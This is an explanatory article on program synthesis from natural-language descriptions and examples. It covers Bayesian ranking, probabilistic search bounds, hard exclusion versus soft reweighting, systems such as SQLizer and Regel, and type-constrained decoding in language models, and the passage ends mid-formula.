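# Program synthesis guided by natural-language descriptions: how language helps search over programs and where it falls short

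## What is program synthesis, and what does a description add to it?

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does what a user wants. The user supplies a specification, which is any statement of what the program should do, and a system called a synthesizer looks for a program that satisfies it. A compiler translates code that someone has already written in full (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, *Program Synthesis*, 2017), whereas a synthesizer has to find the program among many candidates.

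Two conditions completely specify a sorting program: the output contains exactly the items of the input, and no item is larger than the one after it. Few everyday tasks are so easy to specify. Gulwani and colleagues note that a complete formal specification is often as hard to write as the program itself, so most users provide something looser. They give input-output examples, which show the result the program should produce for particular inputs, or a description, which states in ordinary language what the program should do. Many give both.

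### A small task: finding the year

Suppose someone wants to extract the year from each entry in a long column of bibliographic notes. In two examples from *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2019), "Missing page numbers, 1993" should give 1993 and "64-67, 1995" should give 1995.

The synthesizer first needs a language to write its programs in. Often this is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Gulwani and Jain show a tiny one for text. In it, `substr` cuts a piece out of a string, `concat` joins pieces together and `conststr` produces a fixed piece of text. A fourth operation, `pos`, finds the k-th place in the string where the text on the left matches one pattern and the text on the right matches another. Basic operations and constants like these are the primitives of the language. One program that handles both lines is:

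`substr(x, pos(x, " ", Digit, -1), pos(x, Digit, ε, -1))`

It starts cutting at the last place where a digit follows a space and stops after the last digit in the line. (The −1 means "count from the right", and ε sets no condition.)

A synthesizer's search space is the set of programs it could return. Keeping that space small is the main reason to use a DSL instead of Python or C++, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of synthesis methods. Most programs in a language with only the relevant components are at least reasonable for the task, but a task that needs an operation outside the language can't be solved in it.

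The simplest way to search the space of possible programs is enumeration, which means trying candidates one after another. A synthesizer might start with the shortest programs, run each on the examples, and keep any that give the right outputs. This works for short programs but quickly becomes hopeless for longer ones, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. In 2017, Gulwani and colleagues reported that the best tool for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting files, would have meant exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

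### What examples leave open, and what a sentence leaves open

Another problem, even with a fast search, is that too many programs fit. The table shows six candidates for the year task, along with a third line of text that the user has not yet looked at.

| Program | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1987, pages 12-15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| First number | 1993 | 64 | 1987 |
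| Last number | 1993 | 1995 | 15 |
| Last four characters | 1993 | 1995 | 2-15 |
| Everything after the comma and space | 1993 | 1995 | pages 12-15 |
| First four-digit number | 1993 | 1995 | 1987 |

All six fit the first example. The second example removes two of them, and the remaining four give four different answers on the third line. In real search spaces, many more programs fit the examples. Gulwani and colleagues say that the search space of FlashFill, the synthesizer in Microsoft Excel, may contain millions of programs consistent with the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.". *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) reports that in a set of small exercises, hundreds or thousands of programs no longer than the target matched the starting examples.

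More examples would help, but the user has to know which ones. Here the third line is the informative one, and a user would pick it only if they already suspected that page numbers might come last. A synthesizer can also guess which program the user wants, but it will often be wrong. Gulwani and Jain trained a ranking function to prefer natural-looking programs. After one example, its first choice was right on 65% of their test tasks, compared with 37% for a rule that prefers the shortest program.

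Adding the sentence "Extract the year of publication" rules out 15, "2-15" and "pages 12-15" all at once, without the user having to search for an awkward line. But nothing in Gulwani and Jain's small language means "year", so the sentence only helps a synthesizer that can connect the word to strings like 1987.

The sentence also doesn't specify which year to take from "Reprinted 2004, first published 1962", whether "spring '87" should give 87 or 1987, or what to do with a line that has no date. One example per case settles each of these. Rahmani, Raza and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Multi-modal Program Inference* that examples are precise but incomplete, while natural language is ambiguous but more nearly complete.

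A question from a programming forum shows how a description and examples can each clarify what the other leaves unclear. The user wanted a regular expression (a pattern that matches certain strings) for decimal numbers, with at most 15 digits before the comma and at most three after it. The user's examples, such as 12345.1, had a period instead of a comma. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the user meant "period", as the examples make clear. The examples also show that the decimal part is optional. But none of them contains a zero, so they don't settle whether the pattern should accept the digit 0. The description does, because it refers to digits in general.

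Examples are a clumsy way to specify some tasks. "Remove the first word of lines which start with number" contains a condition, so the user has to give examples of lines that meet it and lines that do not, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of conditions. Desai, Karkare and colleagues (2015) use that sentence as a test case in *Program Synthesis using Natural Language*. They add that for a question about flights, it is not even clear what an example would be.

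### Description only, examples only, or both

A synthesizer may work from a description only, from examples only, or from both. Chen and colleagues compared the three approaches on more than 300 regular expressions. Their synthesizer, Regel, found the intended expression in 80% of cases when given both. Search from examples alone found it in 26%, and an existing system that used only the description found it in 43%.

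*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same synthesizer throughout. The study gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the same 25 programming exercises with examples, a description, or both, and asked for each program 100 times. The model solved 15 exercises at least once with 200 examples alone, 13 with the description alone, and 18 with both.

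Counting an exercise as solved after one success in 100 hides a large difference in reliability. Averaged over all 25 exercises, GPT-4o's success rate was about 23% with examples only, 44% with the description only and 54% with both. One exercise asks for the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. GPT-4o got this right 9 times in 100 from examples and every time from the description. On Mastermind, an exercise based on the board game, the examples helped more than the description, with 38 successes from examples, none from the description and 80 from both. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the differences between the settings are more informative than the success rates themselves. Part of the advantage of descriptions may also be recall, since most of the exercises come from public coding sites and a clear description can lead a model to a solution from its training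 data.

### How researchers judge whether a program is correct

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so researchers usually run a program and check its outputs instead of comparing its text with a model answer. The expected outputs can come from hidden tests, which are input-output pairs withheld from the synthesizer. Hidden tests are indispensable when the synthesizer works only from examples, because every program that survives the search already fits the visible ones. Hernandez and colleagues required success on 2,000 held-back pairs as well as the visible ones. The same split works when the synthesizer has both a description and examples. *Neural Program Search* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2018) had ten tests per problem, used three during the search and judged the result on the other seven. When the synthesizer has only a description, it has no expected outputs to check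 against, and all the tests stay hidden.

Researchers can also compare the program's behaviour with that of a reference program. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 136 questions in English with trusted programs in Datalog, a logic language often used to analyse software. A candidate counts as correct only if its output matches the reference output on every held-out input. To check how well those inputs catch errors, the researchers deliberately damaged the reference programs, for instance by deleting a rule, and the inputs exposed 1,440 of the 1,521 damaged versions. They also tested two coding agents, which are language models that can run and revise their code. The agents could try their programs on one visible case. Of the roughly 130 programs per run that passed this case, 15 to 17 failed on at least one held-out input.

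Outside experiments, there is usually no reference program, so the user decides which program is right. Desai and colleagues' synthesizer returns a ranked list of programs, and the user chooses one by reading them or looking at their results. Gulwani and Jain suggest asking the user about an input for which the remaining programs produce different outputs, such as the third line in the table above.

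These ways of judging do not always agree. Wrong programs can pass when there are too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded a popular benchmark's tests 80-fold, and pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. Users may also reject programs that pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes written for open-source projects by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the hidden tests, although the agents had no chance to revise after feedback.

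The most troublesome case for descriptions is a test that requires more than the description states. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming jobs, are broken, some because hidden tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that many task statements in that earlier, related benchmark had several valid interpretations, while the tests covered only one. A synthesizer that picks another valid interpretation fails such a test, and the score does not distinguish this from bad programming.

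### From keyword translation to coding agents

The earliest synthesizers, in the late 1960s, used theorem provers and needed a full logical specification. Examples became popular because they are much easier to supply, and FlashFill brought them to ordinary Excel users in 2013. Descriptions took longer to become popular. The 2015 system of Desai and colleagues used a dictionary that linked English words to the primitives of a domain-specific language, assembled the programs consistent with the words in the sentence, and ranked them. It ranked the right program first for about 80% of more than 1,200 descriptions in three narrow domains. Polosukhin and Skidanov replaced the dictionary with a neural network that used the description to estimate which symbol should come next, so that the search could try likely programs first.

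Then the DSL became optional. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that wrote ordinary Python functions from short descriptions. It solved 28.8% of the problems in the paper's test set, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. By September 2026, Li and colleagues had found that coding agents given an English question, the data format and feedback on one test case wrote correct Datalog programs for up to 86.8% of tasks. Synthesizers that searched from examples alone reached at most 36.0%, even under conditions that favoured them.

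However, Li and colleagues had checked that each of their questions allowed only one intended output, and had added notes where a question relied on specialist vocabulary. People who type a request into a synthesizer don't check it this way. Two questions about descriptions remain: how much search they save, and which parts of their meaning the program fails to capture.

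## How does a description shrink the search?

Enumeration takes longer when the synthesizer tries more wrong programs before the right one. A description can help it try the right program sooner, while the examples are still used to check whether a program is acceptable. A single formula from probability theory combines the description and the examples.

### Combining the examples with the description

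Suppose a user has some program in mind, writes a description of it and supplies a few examples. For each candidate, the synthesizer needs the probability that this is the program the user meant. By Bayes' rule,

P(program | examples, description) = P(examples, description | program) × P(program) ÷ P(examples, description)

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term is the same for every candidate, so the synthesizer can ignore it when ranking them. If the examples and the description are independent of each other for any given program, the first term splits in two:

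P(program | examples, description) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(description | program) × P(program)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021) build their synthesizer on this formula in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*. Independence is only an approximation, because people often choose examples to cover something their sentence left out.

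P(program) is the prior, the probability the synthesizer gives a program before it looks at the present task. Priors usually favour short programs.

P(examples | program) is 1 if the program gives the right output for every example and 0 otherwise. Examples can therefore rule out many wrong programs, but a single mistake in them also rules out the right one. If the user in the year task types 1996 where they meant 1995, the program they want scores 0, however well it matches the description.

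P(description | program) is the probability that someone who wanted this program would write this description. It is rarely 0, because people describe the same thing in many ways. Suppose the four programs that fit both examples in the year task start out equally probable. Suppose also that a user who wanted the first four-digit number would write "Extract the year of publication" one time in 50, and a user who wanted any one of the other three would write it one time in 1,000. Given that description, the program that extracts the first four-digit number has a probability of about 87%. The other three share the remaining 13%, and any of them could still become the most probable if a new example supported it.

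This factor is hard to estimate, and Wong and colleagues learn it from solved tasks. Many synthesizers instead directly estimate P(program | description), which is proportional to the product of the last two factors. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* with a neural network that takes the description as input and a checker that runs each proposed program on the examples.

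The examples contribute only a 1 or a 0, so the synthesizer can rank programs by the other two factors, try them in that order and stop at the first one that fits the examples. That program is the most probable given everything the user supplied, but it may be wrong if other programs fit the examples too.

### Giving every program a probability

A probabilistic grammar assigns probabilities to primitives, since no one can assign them to billions of programs individually. For each kind of gap in an unfinished program, the grammar lists the primitives that could fill it and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that went into it. Each extra choice usually multiplies that product by a number below 1, so shorter programs tend to be more probable.

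In the small text language from the year task, for example, the synthesizer might assign probabilities of 0.5 to `substr`, 0.3 to `conststr` and 0.2 to `concat` when filling a gap that needs a string. If the description contains the word "Extract", the synthesizer could raise `substr` to 0.8 and lower the other two, which would move every program that cuts out a piece of text up the queue.

Many synthesizers work with costs instead of probabilities. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) defines the cost of a choice as the negative logarithm of its probability, so multiplying probabilities becomes adding costs, and the search tries low-cost programs first. With base-2 logarithms, costs are measured in bits, and halving a program's probability adds one bit to its cost.

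The simplest grammars give a primitive the same probability wherever it appears, ignoring useful information about context. If a full stop belongs only at the end of the output, then `concat(x, ".")` is a good choice only there. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, tested how much context helps, using programs proposed by a language model as guidance instead of a user's description. On 100 string-editing tasks, the search found about 28 solutions with fixed probabilities and about 42 with probabilities that depended on the surrounding program.

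### Why a program of probability p takes at most 1/p tries

Suppose the synthesizer tries every program once, in decreasing order of probability, and the right program has probability *p*. Every program it tries before that one has a probability of at least *p*. The probabilities add up to no more than 1, so at most 1/*p* programs can be that probable. The synthesizer therefore finds the right program within 1/*p* tries. If the right program has a probability of one in a million, finding it takes at most a million tries, even if there are billions of less probable programs.

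This argument works even if the probabilities are badly wrong. A poor description can make *p* very small, but the limit holds as long as *p* is above zero. Whether this order is the best one, however, does depend on accurate probabilities. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021) shows that it minimises the expected number of tries if the right program comes from the assumed distribution.

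Sampling programs at random is less efficient than enumeration, because a sampler can draw the same program twice. Sampling needs 1/*p* tries on average to find a program with probability *p*, while enumeration needs at most 1/*p*. Fijalkow and colleagues give an extreme example in which the programs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Enumeration finds the right program in two tries on average. The average for sampling is infinite, because the rare programs take so long to appear.

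A synthesizer that builds programs piece by piece may never reach a solution if it always extends the most probable unfinished program. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) prove in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that this search can follow one endless branch forever while the solution lies on another. They instead divide the number of steps taken to build each unfinished program by its probability, and extend the program with the smallest result. The search then needs at most *d*/*p* extensions to reach a solution that is *d* steps deep and has probability *p*.

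### Five primitives out of 103

Acquaviva and colleagues wrote a DSL with 103 primitives for coloured-grid puzzles, after studying how people explain those puzzles to each other. If any primitive can go in any position, there are 103⁵ programs of five primitives, or about 1.16 × 10¹⁰. They point out that if a synthesizer could pick out the ten relevant primitives, only 10⁵ would remain.

That is a reduction by a factor of about 116,000, or 16.8 bits. A machine that tests 10,000 programs per second would need 13 days for the full space and ten seconds for the reduced one. The saving is so large because narrowing 103 options to ten saves 3.4 bits at each of the program's five positions. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) summarise the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of probable options at each choice and depth is the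 size of the program. A description that points to the right primitives reduces the breadth.

Suppose the synthesizer reads the description, picks ten primitives and discards the other 93, an approach called hard exclusion. If it picks each primitive the program needs with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it picks all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the other 23% of tasks, the right program is no longer in the search space. For programs that need ten primitives, this happens in about 40% of tasks.

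The alternative is soft reweighting, in which the synthesizer gives the ten chosen primitives 90% of the probability, or 0.09 each, and divides the remaining 10% among the other 93, or about 0.0011 each. A program of five chosen primitives then has probability 0.09⁵, so the search reaches it within about 1.7 × 10⁵ tries. If one of the five is outside the chosen ten, the search takes up to about 1.4 × 10⁷ tries, still about 800 times fewer than searching the full space.

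| Needed primitives outside the ten | Share of tasks | Hard exclusion | Reweighting: limit from 1/p | Reweighting: exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | at most 1.0 × 10⁵ tries | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁵ |
| One | 20.4% | never found | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁶ |
| Two | 2.1% | never found | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁷ |
| Three | 0.1% | never found | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁸ |

The last column comes from counting the programs directly. The search first tries the 100,000 programs made only of chosen primitives, then the 4.65 million with one primitive that wasn't chosen, then those with two, and so on. It starts with exactly the programs that hard exclusion would have kept, so when the description is right, reweighting tries no more programs than hard exclusion would. The one advantage of hard exclusion here is that it fails quickly, after 100,000 tries, and the synthesizer can then do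 something else, such as ask the user.

If the right program is equally likely to be anywhere in its group, reweighting takes about 2.2 million tries on average, compared with 5.8 billion for a search without a description. Almost all of those 2.2 million come from the tasks where the synthesizer missed something.

These figures depend on several simplifying assumptions: the program is known to have five primitives, any primitive can follow any other, every program takes equally long to test, and misses are independent. The last matters most, because one unfamiliar phrase might well cause the synthesizer to miss several primitives at once. In the extreme case, where the synthesizer picks either all five or none, hard exclusion loses only 5% of tasks, but the average for reweighting rises from 2.2 million tries to about 400 million.

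### How synthesizers exclude and reweight in practice

*TF-Coder* (2020) describes a synthesizer that does both. It writes code for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and gives every operation a cost. When the user's description suggests an operation, the synthesizer multiplies that operation's cost by 0.75, so a cost of 36 becomes 27. The other operations remain available, except those for "sparse" data (a compact format for tables that are mostly zeros). The synthesizer bars these unless the user's input or output is in that format or the description contains the word "sparse". This spares users from confusing operations they don't need, but it also prevents the synthesizer from finding solutions that use a sparse operation only in an intermediate step, unless the user includes that word.

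Excluding candidates is much safer when it follows from a rule than from a guess about what the user meant. *TF-Coder* reports that in one difficult task, checking which inputs an operation accepts removed 98.6% of the candidates for a single operation. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines this sort of exclusion with soft guidance. Its synthesizer works from logical specifications and uses a language model's probabilities to decide what to try first. It abandons any unfinished program that already violates the specification. For instance, a function meant to add an item to a list can't be correct if it returns an empty list whenever it receives one. The combination solved 30 of 32 problems, while the best search without a language model solved 22 and the language model alone solved none.

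*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) takes a middle course, though its guidance comes from the examples instead of a description. It ranks the primitives, searches with only the most probable ones, and adds the next one or several whenever the search fails. No primitive is permanently excluded, but each new round repeats the earlier ones. In the 103-primitive example, starting with ten and adding one at a time, the search needs up to 12 million tries if the lowest-ranked primitive the program needs is twentieth. If that primitive is ranked last, the search needs up to 2 × 10¹¹ tries, about 18 times as many as trying every program once.

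When time is limited, reweighting can also exclude programs. In the example, a limit of a million tries covers all the programs made of chosen primitives but only about a fifth of those with one unchosen primitive. Hinnerichs and colleagues saw this effect on 587 bit-string manipulation tasks, where the language model's own proposals solved only about 1%. Search without guidance solved 302. With fixed probabilities based on the proposals, two search methods solved only 102 and 57, because programs using primitives missing from the proposals were ranked too low to be reached in time. *Narcissus* adds a constant to every primitive's score so that none scores too far below the rest, and it solved 350.

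### When a description makes the search slower

A description raises the probability of the right program only if someone who wanted that program would be more likely to write the description than a user whose program was drawn at random from the prior. If they would be less likely to write it, the right program moves later in the search. Sundaresan's *Guessing Under Source Uncertainty* shows more generally that guessing in an order based on the wrong distribution takes, on average, at least as many guesses as using the order based on the true one.

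If the program length is known in the 103-primitive example, reweighting is slower than using no description only when all five needed primitives are outside the ten, and then by about 40% on average. The slowdown is limited because the search tries only five-primitive programs. If the program could have one to ten primitives, with each length equally likely, the search can spend far more time on long programs full of the wrong primitives. With three of the five needed primitives outside the ten, it tries about 2 × 10¹⁰ other programs before the right one, whereas a search with no description would find it within 1.2 × 10¹⁰ tries.

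Real synthesizers face the same risk. Barke and colleagues used a language model's attempted solutions to weight the rules in their grammar. On one grid puzzle, this reduced the search from about 450,000 programs to 220,000. But they warn that guided search can be slower than unguided search if the attempts contain many irrelevant operations.

The evidence from actual descriptions is mixed. Acquaviva and colleagues gave their synthesizer 12 minutes of search on each of 183 puzzles. It solved 18 from examples alone and 16 when it also had a description. After extra training on artificial pairs of sentences and programs, it solved 22. These differences are small, but the examples clearly mattered, since the synthesizer solved at most one puzzle from the description alone. Wong and colleagues found larger effects in both directions when they trained a network to predict programs directly from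 examples and descriptions. On string-editing tasks, descriptions raised its success rate from 33% to 46%. On drawing tasks, the best run with descriptions solved 26%, and the best run without them solved 50%.

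## How can a sentence become a partial program that search completes?

Reweighting primitives uses the words of a description but mostly ignores how they fit together. "Print all lines that do not contain 834" points to the same primitives as a garbled request to print 834 unless it contains lines, because the two differ only in grammar. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups built synthesizers that used the structure of a sentence to form a rough partial program. Symbolic search then completed the program piece by piece, checking candidates against exact rules. Large language models have since taken over the task of turning the sentence into a rough program, but some of the checking is still used.

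### Fragments from single words

The 2015 synthesizer by Desai and colleagues built partial programs from the bottom up. Its dictionary linked the word "print" to an operation with two arguments, so the word produced the fragment `PRINT(□, □)`, where each □ is a hole. Other words produced complete pieces. The synthesizer put a complete piece into a fragment's hole whenever the DSL allowed it and the piece and fragment came from different words. It repeated this until nothing new appeared.

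This produces the right program along with many wrong rearrangements of it. One test sentence was an instruction to add "*" at the beginning of the line in which "P.O. BOX" occurs. The candidates included a program that adds "P.O. BOX" to every line containing "*".

Three scores were used to rank the candidates. The coverage score was the share of the usable words that the program used. The mapping score estimated how likely each word was to have the meaning the program gave it. The structure score measured how closely the arrangement of the program followed the grammar of the sentence. The right program and the reversed one tied on coverage and mapping, but the right one scored 4.45 on structure and the reversed one 1.00. No single score ranked the right program first for more than 51.4% of the descriptions in any domain. A weighted sum of all three ranked it first for 82% to 88%, depending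 on the domain, and in the top three for 91% to 95%.

### SQLizer: from a question to a database query

A dictionary of this kind is awkward for databases because every database has its own table and column names. SQLizer, which Yaghmazadeh, Wang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Type- and Content-Driven Synthesis of SQL Queries from Natural Language*, avoided the problem by leaving the names out at first. It wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language, and was intended for users who did not know how their database was organised.

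The researchers' own example is "Find the number of papers in VLDB 2010", where VLDB is a conference. The database, Microsoft Academic Search, had 17 tables and 53 columns. SQLizer first passed the sentence to a semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into formal expressions. The parser generated many possible sketches, scored them with learned weights and ranked this one first:

```
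SELECT count(?[papers]) FROM ??[papers]
WHERE ? = "VLDB 2010"
```

`SELECT` introduces what the query should return, `FROM` the table to look in, and `WHERE` a condition on the rows. Each `?` is a hole for a column, and each `??` is a hole for a table. The words in square brackets are hints from the sentence. Because the sketch doesn't depend on a particular database, the parser needed only 34 training queries, all from a textbook and about an imaginary company.

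SQLizer then tried to fill the holes. Types ruled out many fillings, since a column has to belong to the chosen table and hold the right kind of value. The remaining candidates received a confidence score based on three kinds of evidence:

- **Names.** A table called Publication is a good match for the hint "papers". SQLizer measured this with Word2Vec, a neural network that represents words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers.
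- **Links between tables.** Two tables are more likely to belong together if a column in one refers to rows of the other.
- **Contents.** A condition scores close to 1 if at least one row satisfies it and close to 0 if none does.

SQLizer combined the scores p₁ to pₙ by taking their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the three parts of a query score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their geometric mean is about 0.2, so a single implausible part pulls the query below SQLizer's threshold of 0.35. Multiplying the scores, as a probabilistic grammar does, would also penalise a query just for being long. Ten parts that score 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, but their geometric mean is still 0.9. The drawback of using the geometric mean is that the scores no longer add up to 1 across the candidates, so they aren't true probabilities.

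No way of filling the first sketch reached the threshold, so SQLizer looked for the smallest part that it could not fill confidently but had a rule to repair. It could easily fill in the table for "papers", but not the condition, because "VLDB 2010" appears nowhere in the database. One of its repair rules splits text at a space, which turned the condition into two: one column equals "VLDB" and another equals 2010.

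The second attempt also failed, because no single table contains both values. This time the likely fault was the table, and another repair rule added a join, which combines rows from two tables:

```
SELECT count(?[papers])
FROM ??[papers] JOIN ?? ON ? = ?
WHERE ? = "VLDB" AND ? = 2010
```

On the third attempt, SQLizer filled every hole with high confidence:

| Hole | Filling |
|---|---|
| Table with the hint "papers" | Publication |
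| Table to join | Conference |
| Columns that link the two tables | the conference ID in each |
| Column equal to "VLDB" | the conference's name |
| Column equal to 2010 | the publication's year |
| Column to count | the publication's ID |

The repair rules made up for what users didn't know about the database. Someone who asks about "papers in VLDB 2010" has no reason to suspect that conferences and years are in different tables. Another rule turned a hint such as "average grade" into the average of a column called "grade".

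Yaghmazadeh and colleagues tested SQLizer on 455 questions about three databases and checked the queries by hand. SQLizer ranked the right query first for 78.4% of the questions and in the top five for 88.3%. Accuracy fell only moderately with difficulty, as the right query came first for 34 of the 40 simplest questions and for 71 of the 100 that needed one query inside another or a table joined to itself. When the researchers stopped SQLizer from using types, database contents or repairs, average top-five accuracy fell below 50%.

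The check on contents gives a correct query a low score when no row matches it. This happens, for example, when a user asks how many papers are from a year for which the database has none, so the correct answer is zero.

### Regular expressions: a looser sketch, checked by examples

SQLizer could use the database to test its guesses. A regular expression comes with no database, so Chen and colleagues had their 2019 synthesizer, Regel, test its guesses on examples of strings to accept and strings to reject. In the forum question about decimal numbers, where the user wrote "comma" but meant "period", one of the sketches that Regel derived from the sentence was, in simplified notation:

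`Concat(□{digit, comma}, □{one to three digits, comma})`

`Concat` joins two patterns end to end. The braces list hints, and each hole must contain at least one of its hints but may contain other things. The user wanted one to fifteen digits, optionally followed by a period and one to three more digits. This pattern fits the sketch because its first part contains a digit and its second contains "one to three digits". Neither part has to contain a comma, so the user's mistake doesn't exclude the right pattern, as it would if the sketch required every hint.

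Regel completed its sketches by enumeration, filling one hole at a time. After each step, it built two complete patterns from the partial one: a loose pattern that matched every string any completion could match, and a strict pattern that matched only strings every completion would match. No completion could be right if the loose pattern failed to match a string the user wanted to accept, or if the strict pattern matched a string the user wanted to reject.

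For instance, the search might reach the partial pattern "a digit, then anything except □", where □ can be either a comma or one to three digits. The user wanted to reject the 16-digit number 1234567891234567. Its last 15 digits are neither a comma nor one to three digits, so the pattern accepts the number however the search fills □. Regel could therefore discard the partial pattern without filling it.

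Numbers inside a pattern also enlarge the search space, because "repeat k times" is a different program for every k. Regel left k unknown and calculated limits on it from the lengths of the examples. If a pattern matches only strings of at least k + 1 characters and must accept 12345.1, which has seven characters, k can be at most 6. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy logical conditions, then generated candidate values within those limits. On sketches that both could complete, Regel was about ten times as fast as a version using an earlier pruning method.

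Regel's overall accuracy of 80% combines two very different sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Description and examples | Description only | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 short expressions | 92.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 122 expressions from forum questions | 60.7% | 2.4% | 14.7% |

The forum questions show the value of combining language and examples more clearly, since either source alone was nearly useless. But the figures for Regel and for the examples-only synthesizer include help that a real user might not be able to give. Whenever a synthesizer failed, the researchers added two examples that ruled out its wrong answer, for up to four rounds. A real user would first have to notice that the answer was wrong. With only the original examples, Regel solved 75.5% of the short tasks.

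Chen and colleagues also ran a small study with 20 programmers and computer science students. Participants solved 73.3% of their forum tasks with Regel and 28.3% without it, in the same amount of time.

### A neural network that scores every hole

Polosukhin and Skidanov removed the separate stage of writing a sketch. Their neural network scored the symbols for each hole as the search reached it. The programs were in a small DSL modelled on Lisp, whose programs are easy to represent as trees. For "Given an array, find the sum of its elements", the search might put `reduce`, which combines the items of a list, at the top of the tree. The first argument of `reduce` has to be an array, so the search then considered only symbols that produce arrays. Every unfinished program in the queue was in effect a sketch, and the search could go back to another one if its first choice failed.

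The network and search together solved 85.8% of the test problems, compared with 61.0% for the network alone and 0.6% for search alone. Every search stopped after 100 complete programs, which explains much of the low score for search alone. The descriptions were also unusually regular, because the researchers had generated almost 100,000 problems by recombining a few dozen homework exercises. They doubted that a network trained on these problems would cope with new types of algorithm.

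### Why this worked, and where it stopped

All four synthesizers could work from a mediocre interpretation of the sentence because checking candidates took little compute. SQLizer tried the five most probable sketches and repaired each up to five times. Regel worked on up to 25 sketches in parallel. If one of them was close enough, types, database contents or examples could rule out the bad guesses. The small languages kept the number of completions manageable.

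The same design made the synthesizers hard to extend. For each new domain, Desai and colleagues' method needed a DSL definition and sentences paired with programs, and people had to supply about a fifth of the dictionary by hand. Chen and colleagues themselves wrote training sketches for the forum questions, and Regel still often failed when a question relied on a concept, such as "date", that its parser did not cover. A DSL also has to resemble the way people describe the task. "Contains an even number of a's" is easy to translate into a language that can count, but regular expressions have no counting operation, so a synthesizer would have to work out an equivalent pattern. Desai and colleagues did not expect their method to work in such cases.

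A more basic limit is that search can't restore a requirement missing from the sketch. If SQLizer's parser had dropped "2010" from the example, SQLizer could have added the join, filled every remaining hole with high confidence, and returned the number of VLDB papers from all years. It would not have made another repair, because it makes repairs when a query fits the database poorly, and this one fits well.

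Desai and colleagues' coverage score helps by lowering the rank of programs that ignore usable words, but it can't help when the description leaves something out. In "I want to fly to Chicago on August 15", the user presumably wants to leave from their current city but doesn't say so. Missing information of this kind caused most of the cases in which the right program was not in the top three. An example can reveal an omission only if it depends on the missing information. The forum user had listed 123.1234 as a string to reject, which would expose a pattern with no limit on decimal places.

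### What survives in language models

A language model needs no hand-built parser and can write ordinary programming languages, so moving to a new domain takes much less work. It writes a program one token, or short piece of text, at a time. In constrained decoding, a separate program blocks any token that could not lead to a valid result, and the model chooses among the rest. Like Regel's pruning, this rejects a partial program without trying to complete it.

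The simplest checks enforce grammar, but few compilation errors are grammatical. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, were type errors. They built a checker that determines whether an unfinished program can still be completed with correct types. In one case, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the checker, the model continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but does not compile. The checker blocked this and allowed `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. Across models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method more than halved compilation errors and increased the number of correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5%.

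Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method and reached the opposite conclusion about correctness. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, they ran the same six models ten times on each problem at each of three levels of randomness. In almost every setting, the models wrote correct programs more often without the checker. On one benchmark, the best model's success rate was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

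The checker covered only part of TypeScript, so it sometimes blocked valid code. For example, it did not allow a program to use a function before defining it. On one problem, a model had written `is` and was about to complete it as `isPalindrome`, a function it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked that name, so the model wrote the built-in `isNaN` instead. The finished program had correct types but did the wrong thing. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Hard exclusion had again removed the right program from the search space.

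A short calculation shows when a constraint is harmless. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at each step towards the right answer. If the constraint permits that answer, its probability becomes

P(answer with constraint) = P(answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

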